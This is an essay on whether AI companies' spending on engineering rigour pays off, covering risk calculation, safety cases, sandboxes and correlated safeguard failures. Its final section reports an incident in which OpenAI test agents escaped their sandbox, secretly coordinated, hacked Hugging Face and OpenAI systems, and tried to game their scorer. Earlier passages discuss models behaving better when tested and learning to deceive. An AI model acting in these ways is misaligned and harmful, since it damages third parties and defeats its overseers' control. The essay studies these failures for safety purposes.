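# Engineering discipline and professional norms in AI companies: do the costs of rigour pay for themselves?

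## The argument for rigour, step by step

Some engineers, scholars and former employees of AI companies argue that these companies spend too little on safety engineering and professional practice, and that this is a false economy. They say one major accident would cost the whole industry and its workers more than the precautions that might have prevented it. A major accident here means an unintended event, caused by an AI system or by work on one, that does enough harm to change how the public or the state treats the industry.

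The companies discussed here are the frontier developers, the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These models are large computer programs that get their behaviour from training on enormous amounts of text, code and other data. Because no programmer writes that behaviour line by line, nobody can work out what a model will do just by reading the program, and developers learn most of what they know about it by testing. They sell the models as chatbots, as coding assistants, or as components that other businesses build into their own products.

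An AI agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that takes a series of steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. A chatbot's mistake is usually just a bad answer, but an agent's mistake may delete a database or log in to someone else's computer. Developers therefore test agents in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet and the company's own systems, so that the agents' actions have no effect outside it. Developers have to engineer that isolation too, and it can fail.

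### Rigour, norms, culture and regulation

Suppose a manager at a frontier developer asks an engineer to start a test on Friday evening. Several hundred agents will spend the weekend trying to break into dummy computers inside a sandbox. The engineer notices that the sandbox still has one connection to the outside, for downloading software, and that its only protection is a filter nobody has ever tried to get past. She thinks the run is unsafe.

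Engineering discipline, or rigour, is the set of practices engineers use to find hazards, design against them and show that a system is safe enough before anyone uses it. In a disciplined company, the team would have listed the ways out of the sandbox when it planned the test and found the connection weeks earlier. It would have put a second barrier behind the filter. It would also have had a rule that no run starts until someone has tried and failed to break through the filter, so one person would not have had to deal with the question on a Friday evening.

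Suppose the company has no such rule and her manager tells her to go ahead. Her next step depends on whether she recognises a professional norm, meaning a duty to the public that binds the individual practitioner whatever the employer wants. A structural engineer acts on such a norm when she refuses to sign the drawings for a bridge she expects to fall. Unlike a company's internal procedures, the duty still applies if she changes jobs.

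Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organisation acts when safety conflicts with other aims. It shows in whether her colleagues look at the filter when she brings it up or remind her that the launch is on Tuesday. Written procedures do little where the culture is bad. *Safety culture for AI is important*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the car companies that cheated on emissions tests to argue that most safety measures turn into box-ticking where people do not care about safety.

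Regulation, finally, means binding rules that the state sets and backs with penalties. A law could forbid the weekend run until an outside inspector had approved the sandbox, and it would apply even if no one in the building but the engineer was worried. Some writers use the word more broadly. In the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), David Victor, a professor of innovation and public policy at UC San Diego, describes two functions of regulation. One is to learn about new risks and help firms avoid them, and the other is to constrain firms with rules and penalties. Companies can do much of the learning among themselves, which is what people usually mean by self-regulation.

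A voluntary promise may end up with some legal force. In autumn 2026 the White House and leading AI companies released a voluntary commitment under which each company sets up internal controls and a team to run them, appoints an external auditor, and forms a board committee to oversee the team. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, might be able to punish a company for breaking such a public promise.

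### Four premises and a conclusion

Laid out in order, the argument has five steps: four premises and the conclusion that its proponents draw from them.

1. AI companies apply less engineering discipline than the dangers of their products call for.
2. More discipline would make a major accident less likely.
3. Such an accident would harm the whole industry and its people, and not only the company that caused it.
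4. The expected harm avoided exceeds the cost of the extra discipline.
5. So companies and engineers should bear that cost now.

The first premise compares a company's practices with the dangers of what it makes, not with the practices of other software firms, so it could be true of a company full of excellent programmers. *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard* gives an example from the small team behind the discussion site LessWrong, to which its author belongs. The team works fast and repairs things afterwards, and it once released faulty code that broke the site's front page. This is tolerable for a website, since a broken front page hurts nobody. But the author thinks the same team would need a very different culture before it tried to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can.

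The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on AI and human extinction, uses aviation to illustrate the rigour a dangerous product might require. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect* reproduces part of an investigation into cracked fan blades in jet engines. Investigators knew that the blade in an August 2016 accident had failed after 38,152 cycles of use, and that 15 other cracked blades, found between 2017 and 2019, had averaged about 33,000. The example illustrates rigour well, but the comparison with AI companies is somewhat unfair because aviation developed this habit over decades, largely by investigating crashes.

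The other three premises follow the way engineers commonly reason about risk. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by an engineer with a background in refining and chemicals, starts from two quantities: the probability of a failure and its consequence. Premise 2 is about the probability, premise 3 is about the consequence, and premise 4 multiplies them. If extra discipline lowers the probability of a major accident by Δp, and the accident would do harm H, then the expected harm avoided is Δp × H. The discipline is worth its cost C when

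Δp × H > C.

The argument is weak if either factor is small. Practices from bridge-building or aviation might do little to prevent the ways AI systems actually fail, in which case Δp is close to zero however much a company spends. Or the public might blame only the company responsible, in which case the part of H that falls on the rest of the industry is small. Anyone who includes human extinction in H can justify almost any cost with a tiny Δp, but then the argument no longer depends on the industry's reputation, which is most of what distinguishes it from other arguments for AI safety.

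### Who pays and who gains

Even if premises 1 to 4 are all true, the conclusion does not follow. Premise 4 compares the total harm avoided with the total cost, but the conclusion is that particular companies and engineers should bear that cost. An argument from self-interest can support this only if those who bear the cost are also those who benefit, and they may not be.

Invented figures can illustrate the gap. Suppose a frontier developer can spend $1 billion on testing and containment to lower its probability of a major accident by one percentage point. Suppose also that the accident would cost the developer $30 billion, other AI companies $120 billion, and everybody else $350 billion. The spending then reduces expected losses by $0.3 billion for the developer, $1.5 billion for the industry including the developer, and $5 billion for society. It is a bad investment if H includes only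 the developer's losses, a decent one if H includes the whole industry's, and an excellent one if H includes everyone's.

The claim that rigour pays therefore has three readings, which call for different evidence and different remedies.

If the claim is about one company's interest, it is false in this example, and a manager who considers only the shareholders would be right to reject the measure. Strictly speaking, rejecting it is a "false economy" only if the company's own expected loss is larger than the cost and the company has missed this. Better information might then be enough to fix the problem. Good behaviour may also bring in customers, which would support this reading of the claim. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) notes that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after it stood up to the Pentagon. But customers cannot see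 most of what engineers do to keep a sandbox closed, so that work is less likely to attract them than a public quarrel with a government.

If the claim is about the industry, the example supports it, but four-fifths of the industry's saving goes to the developer's competitors. Each company would like the others to be careful and has a reason to leave the expense to them. Better information will not change that incentive. The companies would need a way to hold each other to a standard, as US nuclear operators did through a peer-review institute they founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The industry claim also depends on one company's accident hurting the others, which is the loss that the $120 billion represents. If customers instead leave the company that had the accident for its rivals, the rivals gain, and the industry has less reason to police itself.

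If the claim is that rigour pays for itself across society, then harm to bystanders counts in full. Economists call this an external cost because it falls on people who didn't make the choice that caused it. The losses of people who would have benefited from a product sooner, had rigour not delayed it, count too. Where rigour benefits society overall but loses the company money, the usual remedies are law, liability for damage, and professional duty. Someone can consistently believe that companies owe the public this care and will never recover the money, but they are then making a moral claim and no longer arguing that rigour pays for itself.

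The engineer with the unsafe test run faces the same gap on a smaller scale. If she refuses to start it, she may lose a promotion or her job. If her refusal prevents an accident, the public and everyone with a career in AI benefit, and she receives one person's share of that benefit.

### Who makes the argument

Joshua Achiam, later OpenAI's head of mission alignment, gave an early and blunt version of premise 2 in a 2021 tweet, quoted in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He thought that AI would "get there" if the field adopted the safety practices common in other professional engineering fields, and he called the wholesale rejection of those practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that otherwise very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he explained that he had in mind hundreds of pages of specification, with particular behaviours and acceptable error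 tolerances for each area of use. He was criticising people who worry that AI might end humanity, a group in which he included himself, rather than company managers, and he did not say in either remark who should pay.

*The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, a March 2025 commentary on the law and security policy forum Just Security, compares AI with nuclear power, which lost public support after a few accidents. It argues that a single disaster in cybersecurity, critical infrastructure or biotechnology could likewise turn Americans against AI and lead to restrictive rules. Those rules would slow drug discovery and economic growth, and might let China overtake the United States. The commentary argues strongly for premise 3 but reaches a different conclusion. It expects private action alone to be insufficient, and calls on the federal government to keep its technical experts,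 collect reports of AI incidents and prepare a joint response with industry.

The commentary counts strict regulation after a disaster as part of the harm, and for the companies it may well be. But someone who thinks the industry needs strict rules anyway would count at least some of that regulation as a benefit, so the figure cannot be used unchanged to judge whether rigour is worth it for society. The commentary's statement that AI systems had not yet caused significant and widespread harm also predates July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed what CNAS, a Washington think tank that also carried the commentary, describes as the first publicly known case of AI models escaping their isolated test environment and hacking into outside systems.

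Others have since given similar warnings. *What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster?* (Pike, 2025) argues for regulating before a backlash, because mounting failures without oversight could end in a freeze like the one that followed Three Mile Island. Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, compares the danger to the burning of the Hindenburg, which ended the airship era. He blames commercial pressure to release products before anyone fully understands their flaws (Sample, 2026, *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'*). Leaders of the AI industry have the same fear, according to Futurism's *Blast Radius*, which draws on reporting by The Economist. Former insiders have given warnings too, including David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October 2026 and finds "far less redundancy and rigor" at AI labs than in nuclear power or aviation, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI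 safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

Akhil Bhardwaj gives the plainest version of the industry reading in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (Live Science, 24 October 2026). He describes the largest AI firms as hostages of one another. When one pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel they have to follow, and when one releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, the others may take it as permission. He expects an incident to cause large-scale harm sooner or later, for instance by shutting down an electricity grid or causing mass misdiagnosis in a health system. He still considers government regulation essential, but he asks whether the companies can act on their own before they lose their credibility and face legal consequences.

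Victor had used the same image for nuclear operators a few weeks earlier. In an interview for KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, he said that the viability of the whole nuclear industry was no better than its worst performer. (He sits on the independent advisory board of the nuclear operators' institute, so he is a sympathetic source.) He and Bhardwaj use the hostage image somewhat differently. Victor is talking about public confidence, which one company can destroy for all of them, however careful the rest have been. Bhardwaj's opening examples show careless conduct spreading from company to company, which can go on for years without an accident. That spread would help explain why discipline is low in the first place, but premise 3 depends on the shared loss of confidence.

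### Two opposite objections

Some critics think that a careful company ships later, earns less and leaves the frontier to less careful rivals, so the accident happens anyway. The same argument is made about countries, with China as the rival. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes how people use this supposed arms race to justify abandoning risk thresholds that date from the nuclear age.

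Others think that no rigour now available would be enough. High-reliability engineers begin by working out exactly what a device must do in every situation that matters. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a safety researcher who spent years alongside such engineers sees no way to do this for an AGI whose whole value lies in doing things that nobody has thought of yet. He still regards their practices as the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, calls even the more cautious companies reckless. These writers doubt premise 2 itself, at least for the most powerful systems and with today's engineering methods, whereas the racing objection denies only that a company in a race can act on it.

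## What engineering discipline consists of, and how well it fits AI

The engineer had to argue about the sandbox on a Friday evening because nobody had examined it earlier. Suppose instead that the team starts a month before the test and works as engineers do on flight controls. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) sets out that work in eight steps, from describing the aircraft's surroundings to arguing that the aircraft is fit to enter service. Engineers return to an earlier step whenever a later one reveals a new danger.

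### The practices in working order

The team begins by specifying what the system must do and in what surroundings. For the sandbox, these include the company's network, the connection for downloading software, any passwords on the machines, and the people who can change these things. The requirement might be that no agent can reach any outside computer except one software store, even after taking full control of its own machine. A tester can check that, but she can't check a requirement as vague as "the sandbox must be secure". A requirement may also set a tolerable failure rate. Aircraft engineers, for example, aim for a design in which they would not expect the worst failures even once in the combined lifetime of all aircraft of that type.

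Engineers next do a hazard analysis, which is a search for conditions that could lead to harm. In one standard method, failure modes and effects analysis, they list the ways each part of a system can fail, what would follow, and whether anyone would notice. For example, the filter on the download connection might crash and block everything, which the team would notice within minutes. It might also let everything through after a faulty update, which nobody would notice until an agent used the gap.

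Checking a system part by part misses accidents in which every part works. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find these. The analyst starts from the losses to prevent, identifies who or what is supposed to keep the system safe, and asks when their action or inaction would allow a loss. In the sandbox, the filter correctly permits traffic to the software store, and the store correctly accepts uploads from anyone. An agent could therefore upload a harmful program that outside computers later download. A table of failed parts would omit this escape route because no part has failed. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply Leveson's approach to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC* and similarly conclude that a good benchmark score describes one component, while harm depends on how that component interacts with people and other software.

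The team records each hazard in a hazard log and names the person who must deal with it. The log grows as the design changes, because safeguards bring hazards of their own. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire-suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay. Once engineers have added it, they must also work out what happens if it fails.

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to decide which hazards deserve the most effort. They break an accident into a chain of events and estimate the probability of each. Suppose the team thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that some agent attacks the filter during a test, and a 1 in 100 chance that such an attack succeeds. The probability of an escape is then 1 in 1,000 per test, which adds up to about a 5% chance of at least one escape over a year of 50 tests.

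The team can place that figure on a risk matrix, a grid with probability along one side and severity along the other. According to MIRI's reliability engineer, competent American oil and gas companies may tolerate a risk in the orange zone for a while as they repair the cause, but they may shut down the whole plant over a risk in the red zone. The highest risk they routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death, which is about the average American's risk of dying in a car crash. Managers see each risk both with and without safeguards. The risk with safeguards is called the residual risk, and somebody has to accept it.

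Defence in depth is the usual way to lower that figure. In addition to the filter, the team gives the agents accounts with no rights on any outside system and installs a monitor that ends the test when it detects unexpected traffic. Such a monitor can be very simple. Operators can keep a nuclear reactor within safe limits by watching a few temperatures, pressures and flows, without following everything in the core, and a traffic monitor can likewise work without anybody understanding why an agent acts as it does. But a rarely needed safeguard can stay broken for months without anyone noticing, which reliability engineers call a hidden failure. The team guards against this by triggering the monitor on purpose before every test.

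The safety case is an argument, built from all this, that the sandbox is safe enough for this test. Its main claim might be that no agent can affect an outside computer during the weekend. Narrower claims about the filter, the accounts and the monitor support it, each backed by evidence such as a record of human hackers trying and failing to get out. Bloomfield and Rushby want the document to include doubts too, which they call defeaters. The team must either refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. An obvious one here is that only two people tried to get out, for an afternoon, whereas several hundred agents will have a weekend.

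A safety case also shifts the burden of proof to the developer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that developers of aircraft and medical devices must show that their product stays within the regulator's limits. Under such a rule, the manager would have to show the engineer that the sandbox was safe, rather than the engineer having to convince him on Friday evening that it was dangerous.

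Evidence can go out of date. If a colleague updates the filter on Thursday, Tuesday's break-out attempts tested a different sandbox from the one the agents will enter. Under change control, the team records the exact version of every component, and nobody changes one without checking which evidence the change affects. A new version of the model also counts as a change, since the agents may have become better at breaking out.

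Once the test is running, the team needs incident and near-miss reporting. If an agent attacks the filter four hundred times and fails each time, a careful team investigates even though nothing bad has happened, whereas a hurried team might delete the record. The careful team also revises its estimates, because an attack in the first test suggests that 1 in 10 was too low. People report incidents and near misses only if doing so does not hurt them. Kroll and colleagues list a culture of "no bad news" among the conditions that have preceded disasters.

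The last practice is giving workers the authority to stop work. On many building sites and in many refineries, any worker may halt a job that looks unsafe, and managers may not punish them for it. With that authority, the engineer could stop the weekend run herself and record her reason, and the run would stay stopped until someone had addressed her concern.

### When safeguards fail together

How much the two extra safeguards help depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each of the three fails on 1% of the occasions when an agent attacks it. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail at once is

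0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million.

Now suppose that 10% of failures have a common cause that defeats all three safeguards. The filter, the accounts and the monitor might all depend on one server, for instance, and an agent might take control of it. The joint failure rate is then about

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001,

or one in a thousand, a thousand times worse. Independent failures add less than one in a million to this, so practically all the remaining risk comes from the shared server. A fourth safeguard on the same server would hardly help. To bring the shared part back down to one in a million, the team would have to ensure that only one failure in 10,000 had a common cause. Moving the monitor to a separate machine, under a different administrator, is a more promising way to spend its money than buying a better filter.

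Engineers rarely know what proportion of failures have a common cause. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that a second, independently developed component makes a system more reliable, but they warn that it is very hard to show by how much.

In their preprint *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025), researchers in Bochum and Bonn, ask whether the techniques for making AI models behave well tend to fail together. They give the example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, all ten techniques would fail at once in one case in ten billion. With perfectly correlated failures, that would happen in 10% of cases, which is worse than relying on one technique that fails 1% of the time.

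They then compare seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. The conditions include a sudden jump in what models can do, models that only pretend to share their trainers' aims, and tasks on which judging an answer is nearly as hard as producing it. The three techniques cheapest to use all train a model on feedback, which comes from people in the first, another AI in the second, and a weaker supervisor in the third. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions.

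Techniques with different weaknesses exist, but they tend to reduce capability more or remain unproven. "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, avoids most of the shared weaknesses, but Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable for the foreseeable future. They also see promise in combining AI debate with representation engineering. In debate, two models argue in front of a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the internal activity associated with traits such as dishonesty. Representation engineering covers four of debate's five clear weaknesses, and debate covers one of representation engineering's two, which is that a model may learn to pretend early in its training. According to Dung and Mai's table, however, both may still fail if a model applies what it learned in training to new situations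 in a dangerous way.

Foom, a science journalism site, reported that in certain foreseeable scenarios the companies' conventional techniques "all tend to fail simultaneously". That is a stronger claim than Dung and Mai made. They reasoned about which conditions could defeat which technique but did not measure any failures, so nobody can tell from their table whether the common-cause share is 10% or 90%. They also left out monitoring, safety testing and other controls on a model that has already gone wrong, so their result does not cover the filter or the traffic monitor. It does give the team a reason to mix training with containment, because training that makes an agent less inclined to escape and a wall that works regardless of the agent's inclinations should share fewer weaknesses than two kinds of training.

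### Does rigour prevent accidents?

Premise 2 is that more discipline would make a major accident less likely. The most cited example is aviation, where airliner designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, the step where engineers check that the system meets its safety requirements. They describe the methods, mostly code review and testing, as elementary, slow and expensive.

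The accidents that still happen start earlier in the process, when someone misses a hazard or writes the wrong requirement. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed because a flight-control system could push the nose down in response to one faulty sensor, a hazard that Boeing had not properly dealt with. This pattern is good evidence that careful checking works when the requirement is right, but it does not show how many accidents the whole set of practices has prevented. Flying became much safer as these practices spread, but engines, navigation and pilot training also improved over the same decades.

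Engineering discipline has worked less well in crewed spaceflight. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, but MIRI's engineer puts the actual failure rate of crewed launches closer to 1 in 100, even after decades of experience and billions of dollars in safety work. Spaceflight is harder than commercial aviation, and it gives engineers far fewer chances to learn, since airlines make millions of similar flights and space agencies make only a handful. AI companies can learn from everyday errors as airlines do, because they see huge numbers of them, but they have even less to learn from than NASA does when the danger is a kind of disaster that has never happened.

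Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied the Three Mile Island accident, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Adding safeguards may not help, since each one makes the system more complex. Perrow also distrusted risk calculations. According to Kroll and colleagues, he complained that engineers multiply a series of small probabilities, some of which are only a manufacturer's assertion, and then ignore the tiny product.

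Other researchers, including Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, asked instead why some dangerous organisations have so few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and found constant training, overlapping checks, open discussion of mistakes, and a habit of letting whoever knows most about a problem decide, regardless of rank. Their account became known as high reliability theory. The political scientist Scott Sagan later tested both theories on the history of American nuclear weapons. He found so many close calls that his conclusion was closer to Perrow's, although the absence of any accidental nuclear detonation seemed to favour high reliability theory.

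Several hundred agents that act at computer speed and can affect one another come close to Perrow's description of a dangerous system. But his theory is a better argument against adding more and more safeguards than against engineering discipline. The team could simplify the system by running five agents instead of several hundred, or by copying all the software into the sandbox beforehand and removing the connection, so that the test needs no filter. Safety engineers generally prefer removing a hazard to guarding against it.

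### What is different about a trained model

The practices fit the sandbox well because it is ordinary computing, but they fit the agent inside it much less well. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the difficulty to two causes. First, a general-purpose model may end up in a hospital, a bank or a video game, so its developer cannot describe its surroundings or list the hazards there. Second, because the model learned its behaviour, nobody can explain in detail how it works, which makes it hard to specify its design and to prove that the design meets its requirements.

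In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that specifying what an AI must not do, such as break the law, is not enough. He argues that a clever AI with a job to finish will find loopholes in rules that are taken literally, however long the list. If the rules are taken in spirit instead, a 300-page list is no easier to enforce than the single rule "Don't do bad things".

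Readers of his essay suggested several ways round this. One pointed to Leveson's methods, which require an engineer to specify only the outcomes to prevent and the conditions that make them possible, rather than everything a system should do. That works when someone outside the model can observe the conditions, as with traffic leaving a sandbox. It works less well for an outcome such as misleading a customer, which may look like any other conversation. Another reader proposed very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate against certain kinds of hacking. Byrnes called that better than nothing and compared it to a car tested only on a warm, dry indoor track, which may be very reliable there and still crash at high speed in cold rain.

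A third reader suggested that if 99.9% of an AI's copies behave well, containing the rest is a familiar problem, like building a dependable institution out of undependable people. The common-cause calculation counts against this, at least when the copies come from a single model. People in an institution have different upbringings and weaknesses, but copies of one model share their training, so an input that misleads one is likely to mislead many.

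The next difficulty is that nobody knows the failure rates. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that an agent tries to escape in fewer than one run in a million, the team needs about three million runs without a single attempt, and those runs must resemble future ones. For aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours, the same calculation gives three billion hours of testing, or more than 300,000 years. Aircraft engineers instead use their knowledge of the parts to predict how the whole will behave, then test whether the measurements match the prediction. If they don't match, the engineers know they have misunderstood something. Developers of AI models have no comparable theory from which to predict, so a passed test gives them much less reason to expect the next case to go well.

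In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) doubts that a target failure rate such as one in a billion makes sense for AI behaviour. Researchers have no long record of failures, no agreed list of the ways a model can fail, and no guarantee that next year's model will fail in the same ways as this year's. Navaie still wants stronger evidence when the possible harm is more severe.

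Unlike a bridge, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere. If it does, every test of its behaviour can mislead at once, which is the kind of common cause of failure that defence in depth is supposed to exclude. Training can make this worse because, as MIRI's engineer points out, a model trained to pass tests for deception may learn to deceive more skilfully, which would hide a failure that had been evident.

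*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) mentions a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They reported that a training method had cut the rate of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's wishes, from over 10% to under 1%. An engineer would welcome a tenfold reduction, but would then ask whether the model schemed less or only noticed more often that it was being tested.

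One research effort, "guaranteed safe AI", tries to restore the missing proof. It would use a mathematical description of the world and a formal definition of safety to let a separate program verify what an AI proposes to do. Bloomfield and Rushby rate it above most AI safety work but find only three of their eight steps in it. The missing steps include hazard analysis, which they consider one of the hardest and most error-prone. Feakins and colleagues expect formal proof to be difficult for large neural networks, since engineers have long doubted that it is practical even for much simpler software.

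### A dispute over words

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, thinks AI companies have adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering without its substance. She and Sarah Myers West call this "safety revisionism" in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, and she discussed it again in 2026 on *The AI Safety Circus*, an episode of the podcast Computer Says Kill.

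"Red-teaming" is one of her examples. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. In AI, the term has come to mean trying to get harmful outputs from a model. For the sandbox, AI red-teaming would test whether the agent can be talked into writing an attack, while security red-teaming would test whether the monitor raises an alarm and whether anyone answers the phone outside working hours.

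Engineers use a safety case to show that a system meets a limit on risk. In a democracy, that limit should come from public decisions about how much risk people will bear. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to help set the limit itself. A company that does this decides both how safe its system must be and whether it meets that standard. They also argue that nobody can assess the safety of a general-purpose model in the abstract. Aviation authorities, by comparison, certify a particular type of aircraft against requirements for that type, not vehicles in general.

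Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, share part of this criticism. They find that most safety cases for AI address only whether the system is safe at release, and rely on testers having found nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because test planes didn't crash. But they think this can be fixed, and sketch a safety case that runs from the choice of training data to monitoring after release.

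They also see a possible parallel between the security levels in AI companies' policies and the safety integrity levels of older industries. The parallel is weak on one important point, because the AI companies' levels set no limit on how often precautions may fail. They are mostly defined by what a model can do and which precautions should follow. At safety integrity level 2, by contrast, a protective function may fail between 0.1% and 1% of the times it is needed, and at level 4 no more than 0.01%.

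Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a different objection to safety cases. He thinks that writing them harms people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case consists largely of gathering evidence, from the start of a project to its end. They agree with Greenblatt about the danger, and people in their profession use the term "paper safety" for a safety case written to approve a decision already taken. Whether a company avoids this depends a good deal on whether the people who look for defeaters report to the manager who wants to launch.

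The dispute over terms reflects a disagreement about what the field is for. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a tension between a broad view, on which any work to reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety, and a growing tendency to treat it as a branch of safety engineering. The choice between these views also affects who has a say. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) traces how leading AI companies use public statements about safety to establish authority, responsibility and legitimacy.

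Kroll and colleagues go further than Khlaaf and reject the idea that AI is too new for existing safety science. They regard talk of existential risk from future systems as a distraction from the harm present systems do. Byrnes and MIRI's engineer disagree with them, but the two sides are mostly discussing different systems. The older methods apply almost directly when a hospital uses a model to decide which patients need extra care, since the hospital can describe its patients, list what could go wrong and watch the results. Byrnes is right, however, that nobody can yet begin to specify an AI that would run a company on its own for years.

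### What a developer can use now

Containment, change control and incident reporting work without any theory of how a model thinks. Engineers can describe a sandbox in terms of machines, accounts and traffic, which they have decades of experience securing. A company can record which model it tested on which configuration, and investigate an agent's attack on a filter as it would any intruder's. Nothing about AI prevented companies from doing this before the containment failures of 2026. The only new problem is that agents improve with every release, so a filter that stopped last year's agents 99 times in 100 may do much worse against this year's.

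Engineers cannot prove in the same way that a model will behave well. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that random tests, red-teaming and similar methods give "very low confidence", and that applying them more diligently will not be enough because the most dangerous systems need a different method of engineering. MIRI's engineer adds that a mature industry does not begin an operation unless it can show that the operation is safe enough. Someone who takes the discipline seriously may therefore conclude that a company should not build certain systems yet, which is a much larger demand than better sandboxes.

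Containment also protects people mainly while a model stays contained, but customers buy agents to read their email, change their files and spend their money. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding an untrustworthy component with simple, well-tested guards, which remains possible after release for some kinds of work. A company can put a firm spending limit on an agent that orders supplies, but it cannot set a similar limit on one that gives medical advice, because the harm depends on the advice and on what the patient does with it.

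## How far AI companies fall short of it

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a test much like the one that worried the engineer. It ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, 898 tasks that measure how well a model can break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and over the weekend of 11 July about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers.

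OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, gave an outside account of what the agents had done. They work for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI.

Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents involved mostly had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the program that would score them. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got each answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI reports that agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded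 four private code repositories. It says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this. The table follows the company's own account.

| Date (2026) | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
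| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test | Staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a crash, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask about its own data |
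| 19–20 July | Another alarm led responders back to ExploitGym | They stopped the tests and linked them to the break-in |

The decision on 27 June is the hardest to reconcile with engineering discipline. Responders already knew that agents in a hacking test were passing messages and using an internal service to get at the network, neither of which they were supposed to be able to do. No outsider had been hurt, and to a tired person on call on a Saturday this may have looked normal for a hacking test. Even so, on a site where any worker can stop a job, one person's doubt would have been enough to end the run.

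The response on 5 July was more thorough. Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' passwords and told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. But they did not understand what the agents' cooperation meant for containment, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, within a day or so of the restart. OpenAI says the people leading the response did not know about the message board or grasp its importance. Another team had seen it in late May, though, and responders had come across it on 27 June. A hazard log would have put these observations in one place.

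Some people at OpenAI knew in late May that its models were getting onto the open internet, though Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, write that the company knew. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the company's summary for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that they "should have". Only the summary's wording clearly admits a failure of practice.

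Hugging Face found the break-in itself. It had already called in the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. Agents set off the alarm of 19 July by breaking into OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI describes as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Responders connected the two on 20 July, when they found stolen Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and contacted the company. If the agents hadn't also broken into OpenAI's systems, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover their role in the Hugging Face attack.

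### The missing safeguards

OpenAI had deliberately switched off some of its safeguards, including the filters that block hacking requests in its commercial products. This was defensible, because a company can learn little about how well a model can hack if the model refuses to try. But such tests need containment, just as engineers who test jet engines to destruction do so in buildings designed to contain the debris.

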